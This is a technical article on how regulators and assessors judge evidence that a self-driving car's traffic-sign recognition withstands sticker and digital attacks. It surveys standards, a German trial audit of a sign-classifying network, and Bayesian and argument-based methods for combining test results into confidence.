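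The same proposals leave much to judgement. Assessors can evaluate test coverage by operating environment, the car's driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules. According to a footnote, none of these alone can document coverage reliably. Threats are not on the list, so a manufacturer could do well on all four without testing any attack. Laboratories do not need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the main standard for test laboratories. For tests of the car's fallback response, the drafters removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size, but they still encourage manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios.

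A manufacturer could therefore submit three error-free drives towards an altered sign without breaching any published minimum, and the assessor would have to recognise how weak that evidence is.

Further changes are under discussion. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining end-to-end systems separately, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to reproduce their behaviour. The Netherlands presented a management system for AI in which company processes would cover data, development, testing and changes to models. There would be no AI-specific test procedures, and updated models would not each need a new approval. This would suit developers who retrain their networks often, but would provide good evidence about sticker attacks only if the process included new attack tests after each update.

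### Three safety standards

Developers use voluntary standards to organise their safety cases. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to read a sign in low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which belong to ISO/SAE 21434, but that standard covers electronic systems within the vehicle. A developer who reads both narrowly could leave an altered sign out of both analyses, by treating it as an attack under ISO 21448 and as part of the road under ISO/SAE 21434.

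UL 4600 requires a cybersecurity plan as part of the safety case but leaves the technical details to security standards. The safety case is therefore a good place to state the stop-sign claim, but UL 4600 gives little guidance on how to test it.

ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, was still a draft in 2022, when the German researchers Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues reviewed the existing standards in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*. They describe the draft as defining risk factors for vulnerabilities in the behaviour of AI. A network that misreads a sign because of a sticker has such a vulnerability, whoever put the sticker there. Rating the attacker's skill and equipment would still fall under ISO/SAE 21434.

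### Fifty requirements for AI in vehicles

Alagarswamy and colleagues, who worked at the car supplier ZF, the IT security testing company TÜViT and BSI, tried to fill the gap with requirements published in December 2022. They extracted the parts of the existing standards relevant to AI and added AI-specific wording. This produced 50 requirements on performance, robustness, explanations of the AI's decisions, external monitoring and documentation.

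The requirements follow the risk levels of ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. These levels run from A (lowest) to D (highest) and depend on how often a hazardous situation arises, how well people can control it and how severe the injuries could be. For each level, the catalogue lists each requirement as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. An assessor determines a function's risk level, then selects the requirements that apply.

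For each selected requirement, the assessor sets and justifies any parameters, describes the procedure, and gives a pass or fail verdict. Some requirements call for measurements, some for documents and code, and some for both.

The team considered ten functions for a trial audit and chose a traffic-sign assistant, which shows the current signs to the driver but does not control the car. They rated its safety relevance as low, but attacks on it were easy to carry out and it needed few resources to build. Lane keeping and road user detection mattered more for safety but would have left time for fewer tests.

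They then trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, to classify cropped pictures of 43 types of sign from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign images. They assumed that another network had already found the sign, so the audit provided no evidence about signs that the car fails to detect.

### The trial audit

Alagarswamy and colleagues tested three requirements, all of which the catalogue highly recommends at every risk level:

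| Requirement | Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | simulated heavy rain; more than 90% of signs must be correct | about 79% correct | fail |
| 7, with an attack as the worst case | digital attack; same threshold | about 21% correct | fail |
| 30: training, test and evaluation data are independent | review of documents, code and data | three separate sets | pass |
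| 33: the model's decisions have an explanation | heat maps for 60 images of each sign type | attention on the centre of the image | pass |

The rain test used 2,580 pictures, enough to give a 95 percent interval of about 77 to 81 percent for the network's accuracy, so chance does not explain the failure. The researchers leave it to experts to judge whether the simulated rain resembled real rain.

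The 90 percent threshold was only an example, and it would be a poor one for the stop-sign claim because it applies to average accuracy across all types of sign. If the 2,580 pictures were spread evenly across the types, 60 showed stop signs. A network that misread all 60 and recognised everything else would score 97.7 percent and pass. To assess the stop-sign claim, an assessor needs a separate result for stop signs.

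The attack was *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Auto-PGD is based on. The paper gives the attack's budget as 0.3 without a unit. If each pixel could change by up to 30 percent of the full brightness range, an undefended network should get nearly every image wrong, and the 21 percent it still recognised may mean the attack got stuck. If 0.3 limits the combined change across all pixels, the attack was tiny and the result is much more alarming. The network fails the requirement either way, but an assessor would need the unit to compare it with another network.

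Alagarswamy and colleagues did not use a printed sign. They acknowledge that physical attacks are a larger threat and that testing against them is more important. They also want later audits to use real hardware and systems more like those in production cars.

The network passed Requirement 30 because the developers had split the images into three sets before training. Separate files are not always independent, since two photographs taken a moment apart show nearly the same thing, so the researchers say that images from one recording should not be used in more than one set. Making the sets fully independent would still not make the test images resemble those an attacker would create.

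For Requirement 33, the team used *GradCam*, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. In all the images they checked, the most important area was the centre, where the sign is. This test can identify a network that recognises signs by their background, such as trees, but it is little help against stickers, because a sticker is also on the sign and a network can rely on the right area and still give the wrong answer. The network passed this test but misread about 79 percent of the attacked images.

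The audit shows that assessors can turn broad requirements into tests with clear results, but it is weak evidence that they would do so in a real approval. This is because the same team wrote the requirements, built the network and judged it, and neither a manufacturer nor an approval authority had anything to lose from the result.

### From test criteria to a process

BSI called the first project a step towards a Technical Guideline. B2B Cyber Security reported that in the follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, ZF would again work with TÜViT to develop concrete test criteria and recommendations for BSI by September 2024. BSI hoped that these would later contribute to vehicle safety tests.

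The project seems to have produced something more general. *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, an article by the consultancy ADVISORI, reports that the project developed a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria for AI systems. In January 2025, BSI submitted a guideline with a very similar purpose to the UN working party on automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Federal Office for Information Security* lists it as "Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive". This guideline is probably the project's main result.

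A process for deriving criteria is probably more useful to an assessor than a fixed threshold. The trial's 90 percent threshold had no basis beyond the example, and a figure that is right for a sign display would be far too low for a car that drives itself. But a process is less convenient, because two manufacturers can follow it and arrive at different thresholds. The assessor then has to judge the reasoning behind each threshold as well as the test result.

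In July 2026, BSI also published A5, a draft framework for auditing AI systems in general, with comments open until the end of August (described in usd's *A5*, 2026). A general framework could make audits more consistent, but someone would still have to decide how to test a car's perception against stickers.

### US and UK guidance

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. In July 2026, it opened a year-long consultation on 15 possible chapters, including ones on the safety case, safety management and advanced test methods. No chapter title listed by GlobalAutoRegs mentions cybersecurity, although a chapter on testing could cover attacks.

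The agency's separate *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, updated in 2022, is more specific about the threat. In it, the agency asks manufacturers to consider manipulation of sensor signals, such as altered road signs, false satellite signals, blinded cameras and spoofed LiDAR. This guidance is clearer than anything in Annex 5 of Regulation 155. But the document is voluntary and does not specify how many test drives a manufacturer should do or how capable its testers should be.

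Under the UK government's 2017 principles for vehicle cybersecurity, a vehicle should withstand malicious data, including from jammed or spoofed sensors. It is debatable whether a sticker counts as spoofing, because the camera accurately records a sign that someone has changed. The principles also describe an outcome and let the manufacturer choose the evidence for it. BSI similarly states that automated driving systems must show "maximum resilience" against attacks, but no test can confirm this without a specified rate and threat model.

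A developer can cite official guidance to show that altered signs are a recognised threat, and an assessor can cite it when asking for tests. However, the guidance gives no basis for deciding whether a test of 30 drives is enough.

Certificates from outside auditors need the same scrutiny. An auditor who has examined only a company's safety management has accepted evidence about its processes. A certificate would count as published acceptance of an attack test only if the auditor's report named the attack, the system and the result, as the German trial did for its digital attack.

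### Acceptance by kind of evidence

The table shows the highest degree of acceptance each kind of evidence has in the rules, guidance and assessment described here. "Offered" means that researchers or developers use the evidence, but none of these sources requires, names or accepts it. Confidential assessments may have given some evidence greater acceptance. The requirements of Regulation 185 apply only once it is in force.

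| Kind of evidence | Degree of acceptance | Source | Does the source apply it to attacks on perception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of company processes | required | UN Regulations 155 and 185 | not explicitly |
| Manufacturer's security tests, including penetration tests | required, but the method is open | UN Regulation 155 | altered signs are not listed |
| Test drives with the complete car | required | UN Regulation 185 | not named in public summaries |
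| Simulation | required, with proof of credibility | UN Regulation 185 | not named in public summaries |
| Monitoring after sale | required | UN Regulations 155 and 185 | only as part of cybersecurity threats in general |
| Comparison of data from several sources | named as a countermeasure | UN Regulation 155 | yes, for manipulated sensor data |
| Coverage metrics | named in draft guidance | guidance for UN Regulation 185 | no, only to driving conditions, skills and rules |
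| Plausibility checks using context | named in official guidance | BSI | yes, for projected signs |
| Fixed robustness tests | used in a published assessment; the network failed | German trial audit | no, simulated rain |
| Attack computed against the network | used in a published assessment; the network failed | German trial audit | digital attack only |
| Heat maps of the network's attention | accepted in a published assessment | German trial audit | no |
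| Red-teaming | offered | – | – |
| Adaptive attacks on a car's defences | offered | – | – |
| Redundancy analysis under attack | offered | – | – |
| Mathematical guarantees against patches | offered | – | – |

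## Combining different kinds of evidence into one level of confidence

An assessor who accepts several of these kinds of evidence still has to decide whether they are enough together. In doing so, it is easy to confuse the failure rate in the stop-sign claim, 1 in 100 approaches, with the assessor's *confidence*, which is the probability that the claim is true. An assessor who is 85 percent confident sees a 15 percent chance that the failure rate is higher than claimed. In that case, the actual rate could be 2 percent or 100 percent.

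The rates can be combined with ordinary arithmetic. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) build a safety case for perception whose top claim gives an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. Lower claims give limits on how often certain patterns of misperception occur and how often the car is in a situation where they would be dangerous. Each level follows mathematically from the one below, so the only uncertain inferences are those from test results to the lowest claims, and confidence is a measure of how far to trust them.

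### Arguments that list their doubts

In *eliminative argumentation*, confidence grows as the developer removes reasons for doubt. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, proposed this as a basis for judging a safety case. The developer lists the defeaters and then shows which of them the evidence eliminates. For the stop-sign claim, they might include:

- **A doubt about the claim:** a poster over the whole sign makes the car miss it.
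- **A doubt about the evidence:** the test logs left out late stops.
- **A doubt about the inference:** the testers were less skilled than a real attacker.

The method produces a list of resolved and unresolved doubts, which its designers also express as a count, such as 5|6 when the developer has resolved five of six doubts. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), nothing defines how much confidence should rise with each resolved doubt. A developer can also easily inflate the count without any new evidence, since splitting one resolved doubt into ten smaller ones turns 5|6 into 14|15.

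Assurance 2.0 is a method that starts with a positive argument and then attacks it. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess such a case by its logic, probabilities, response to challenges and remaining risks. To counter confirmation bias, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a counter-case, which here would argue that the car will drive through the junction.

The assessor calculates probabilities last. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives two formulas for a step in which every sub-claim must hold. If the sub-claims are independent, the assessor multiplies the confidence in each. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100 percent, which is safe because the chance that at least one sub-claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the doubts. With confidence of 90, 95 and 98 percent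 in three sub-claims, the first formula gives 84 percent and the second 83. With twenty sub-claims at 98 percent each, the results are 67 and 60 percent.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either formula for general use, because the calculated confidence always falls towards the top of the argument and hardly depends on the argument's structure. When two sub-claims address the same danger in different ways, the second should raise confidence. Their newer method therefore uses different formulas depending on why a claim has several sub-claims.

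### Bayesian networks, belief functions and worst-case estimates

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows showing which ones affect which. For the stop-sign claim, one statement might be "the testers' prints are as effective as an attacker's", with arrows to the results of the penetration test and the adaptive attack. The assessor supplies a probability for each statement that has no arrows pointing to it. For each of the others, the assessor fills in a table of its probability under every true-or-false combination of the statements that affect it. Software then calculates the probability of the claim. The network can represent a weakness that two tests share, but only if the assessor has thought of it and can estimate its probability.

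*Dempster–Shafer theory* separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The assessor divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose the assessor assigns 0.6 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.3 uncertainty to a clean result from an adaptive attack, and 0.5, 0 and 0.5 to a clean penetration test. The standard combination rule multiplies the opinions, discards the share in which they contradict each other and rescales the rest. This gives about 0.79 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.16 uncertainty. But the rule assumes that the evidence is independent, which it isn't if the two teams tried similar prints.

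*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the assessor for less. The assessor states only part of a belief, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any complete belief consistent with it would give. Suppose an assessor is 50 percent confident that a certain print makes the car fail on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches. The car then completes 299 runs without a failure. In the worst case, the good half of the belief lies at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other half just above 1 in 100. The assessor's confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100 is then

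0.5 × 0.999²⁹⁹ / (0.5 × 0.999²⁹⁹ + 0.5 × 0.99²⁹⁹) ≈ 94 percent

If the assessor had said only "50 percent confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100", the worst-case confidence would stay at 50 percent after any number of clean runs, because a car with a rate just above the limit passes almost as often as one just below it. Bloomfield and Rushby mention worst-case estimates as a way to combine judgement with failure-free testing. The 94 percent applies only to the print on the track, because the worst case is taken over the beliefs the assessor might hold and not over the prints an attacker might use.

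### When a second argument lowers confidence

Developers sometimes support one claim with two separate arguments, or "legs", hoping that a flaw in one will not affect the other, as with redundant sensors. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network to examine whether redundancy works for arguments.

The claim was that a software-based safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The first piece of evidence was 4,602 tests without a failure. Its weak point was the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each test result is correct. The second was a formal verification that the software meets its specification, and its weak point was the specification itself. The two weak points were related, because a mistake in the specification is likely to affect the oracle too.

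In one plausible example, each leg of the argument alone left a doubt of 12 percent, and together they left 4.5 percent. The improvement is large, but multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have understated the remaining doubt at 1.4 percent. In another example, testing alone left 7.4 percent, verification alone left 12 percent, and the two together left 6.2 percent, so adding verification to testing helped little.

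In a third, stranger example, adding successful verification to failure-free test results lowered confidence in the claim. Confidence started at 80 percent. Verification alone raised it to 96.6 percent, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raised it to 99.96 percent, but the two together raised it to only 96.7 percent.

Under the assumptions used, the software was very unlikely to be perfect even if the specification was correct, and verification would almost always catch an imperfect system. If the specification was wrong, any system would pass. A pass therefore suggested that the specification was wrong, and it raised the probability of this from about 0.04 percent after the tests to 3.7 percent.

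Littlewood and Wright admit that some of these numbers may not be realistic, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. The example still disproves the general rule that a second favourable argument can only help. It also shows that two confidence figures are not enough to calculate a joint one, because neither shows which doubts apply to both arguments. In tests of the stop-sign claim, a logging system that misses late stops would be the equivalent of a faulty oracle. If both test teams used it, late stops would be missing from both sets of results.

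### Three clean results for the stop-sign claim

Suppose an assessor starts with 50 percent confidence in the stop-sign claim. The developer then submits clean results from a penetration test, a fixed test suite and an adaptive attack. The assessor estimates how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. These numbers are only illustrative:

| Clean result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio |
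|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Fixed suite | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The ratio shows how strongly a result favours the claim. A clean suite is weak evidence because most bad cars would also pass it. If the results are independent, the chance of all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.812, for a good car and 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.144, for a bad one. Confidence rises to

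0.5 × 0.812 / (0.5 × 0.812 + 0.5 × 0.144) ≈ 85 percent

But bad cars differ. Some are weak to attacks that the testers know, and others only to attacks that they do not. Suppose the assessor divides the 50 percent chance that the claim is false into 35 percent for the first kind and 15 percent for the second. The chances in the table for a false claim now apply only to the first kind. A car of the second kind passes every test as often as a good car, because none of the tests includes the attack that would defeat it. Confidence after three clean results is then

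0.5 × 0.812 / (0.5 × 0.812 + 0.35 × 0.144 + 0.15 × 0.812) ≈ 70 percent

More clean tests from the same repertoire gradually rule out the first kind of bad car. They never change the ratio of 50 to 15 between good cars and the second kind, so confidence cannot rise above 50/65, or about 77 percent. The difference from the independent calculation grows with each repetition of the three tests:

| Clean rounds | Treated as independent | With unknown attacks |
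|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 70% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 77% |

An assessor could object that 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 were meant as averages for all bad cars. In that case, the tests must catch the first kind more often than the table shows. One round then gives 76 percent, and the ceiling is still 77 percent.

The ceiling depends entirely on how the assessor divides the bad half:

| Weak only to unknown attacks | Confidence after one round | Ceiling |
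|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 100% |
| 5% | 79% | 91% |
| 15% | 70% | 77% |
| 25% | 63% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

No test result provides the figure in the first column, but cases such as the improved attack on the Hesai XT32 suggest that it should not be close to zero.

### What raises the ceiling

**Different testers** can raise the ceiling if they know attacks that the first teams do not. If a new team's attacks cover 10 of the 15 percentage points, the ceiling rises to 50/55, or 91 percent. If the chances of a clean result are the same as for the adaptive attack, 0.9 for a good car and 0.3 for a car with a weakness the team knows, a clean result raises confidence from 70 to 83 percent. A team that has read the same papers and uses the same software as the first teams would add much less, so the assessor should ask what the new team tried that the others had not.

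**Design limits** can remove a whole class of attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Suppose the developer restricts the claim to signs on the map and makes the car stop at them whatever its cameras detect. A print can then no longer cause a violation at those signs, unless the map is wrong or the software ignores it. If these exceptions make up 2 of the 15 points, the other 13 move to the good half, because a design change turns bad cars into good ones, whereas a test can only identify them. The ceiling becomes at least 63/65, or about 97 percent. However, the narrower claim no longer covers the road crew's temporary sign.

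Certificates also cover designs that nobody has tried. If 5 of the 15 points came from small single stickers, and certificates held on nearly all approaches, the ceiling would rise to 50/60, or 83 percent. Current certificates fail far too often to justify that increase.

**Field reports** can reveal attacks that no test team knew about. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "contextual doubt" for doubts that arise from outside the developer's control, and suggests monitoring the safety case during operation. Reports of successful attacks are more useful than their absence, because a year without reports may only mean that nobody tried. Suppose a car has an unknown weakness, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that someone exploits the weakness and the developer finds out. One year without a report reduces the 15 points to 12 and raises the ceiling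 to 81 percent. Five years without a report raise it to 91 percent, but only if the software stays the same, which is rare.

### After one successful attack

Suppose the penetration test and the suite are clean, but the adaptive testers find a print that makes the car drive through the junction. By the same estimates, the testers have a 10 percent chance of finding a failure if the car is good and a 70 percent chance if it has a weakness they know about. Confidence falls to about 26 percent. Some confidence remains because a car that meets the claim is still allowed an occasional failure.

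If the testers then repeat the attack ten times and the car fails at least twice, confidence in the claim falls to about 0.3 percent. This assumes that the chance of at least two failures is 50 percent for a weak car and about 0.4 percent for a car that just meets the claim. The two earlier clean results now make almost no difference.

In a structured argument, the print demonstrates an objection that had only been possible, so the developer has to withdraw the claim for this version of the car. An attacker needs only the one print, so it would be wrong to call the case 95 percent complete because 19 of 20 doubts are resolved. The developer also has to add new doubts, because variants of the print may work too, and the earlier testers may have missed the original for a reason that affects their other results.

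A repair does not restore the 70 percent, because the clean results came from the old software. If the print was a kind of attack the first testers would not have tried, the assessor's 15 percent was probably too low as well. Raising it to 25 percent would lower the ceiling for the repaired car to 67 percent.

### The case against confidence numbers

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence and republished their critique in 2017. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related ideas, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each method's published example and then altered it to see whether the results remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve.

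One of these was an argument that a system is safe because its developers had dealt with 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence for one hazard with evidence that was almost entirely unfavourable, the score for the safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the argument was still acceptable under the method. When they then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.08.

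In another method, confidence that the developers had found all the hazards had almost no effect. Lowering it from 99.9 to 0.1 percent reduced confidence in the system's safety from 90 to 86 percent.

The stop-sign calculation can go wrong in a similar way. If the developer divides the fixed suite into ten parts and treats each as an independent clean result with a ratio of 1.2, the suite's ratio rises from 1.2 to 5.6. Confidence in the independent calculation rises from 85 to 96 percent, although nobody has tested anything new.

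Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the methods give trustworthy results in practice. The papers reported one experiment with 31 Master's students and one survey of 21 safety experts, and otherwise relied on worked examples and the reputation of the underlying mathematics. Graydon and Holloway do not claim that the mathematics is wrong, but they want researchers to show that different people get similar results from the same argument, that insignificant differences in how people write an argument have little effect on the result, and that low confidence correlates with more accidents.

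Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these counterexamples. It calculates confidence only after the argument has passed a check of its logic and the assessor has dealt with the defeaters. If there is strong evidence against the solution to one hazard, the argument should fail at this stage, so good results elsewhere could not hide the problem. This is a convincing answer to the first counterexample. However, the method does not supply reliable input figures, which still come from the assessors' judgement, and avoiding known counterexamples does not show that the results predict accidents.

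They also point out that words can mislead, but acknowledge that numbers can too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

### What an assessor can check

With a numerical argument, an assessor can repeat the calculation, change the inputs and ask where each one came from. Some inputs can be measured. To estimate how often adaptive testers miss a weakness they should know, an assessor could give them 20 recognition networks with planted weaknesses. If they miss 6, the estimate is 0.3, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.12 to 0.54. As the miss rate rises across this interval, confidence after three clean results falls from 74 to 66 percent. But an assessor can't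 plant a weakness to an unknown attack, so the 15 percent remains a judgement.

With a qualitative argument, the assessor can check whether each doubt has an answer, whether the cited evidence supports that answer, and who accepted the doubts that remain. A second assessor can list doubts without seeing the developer's list, then compare the two. If the second list contains several serious doubts missing from the developer's, the developer's review was poor. An unknown attack can stay on the list as an open doubt, without an invented percentage. However, two assessors may both write "high confidence" when one means 70 percent and the other means 99 percent.

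In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues described calculating confidence as a research topic. They expected assessors in many cases to work qualitatively until they judged that no significant doubt remained. This qualitative approach is still the better basis for approving a car, because a list of doubts should show a working attack that a single total can hide.

Numbers are more useful for deciding what to test next. After the three clean results, another clean run of a similar suite would raise confidence from 70 to 71 percent. A clean result from the new team would raise it to 83 percent if the team's repertoire covered 10 of the 15 points, or to 78 percent if it covered only 5. None of these figures is accurate enough to justify approval, but the developer should hire the new team either way.
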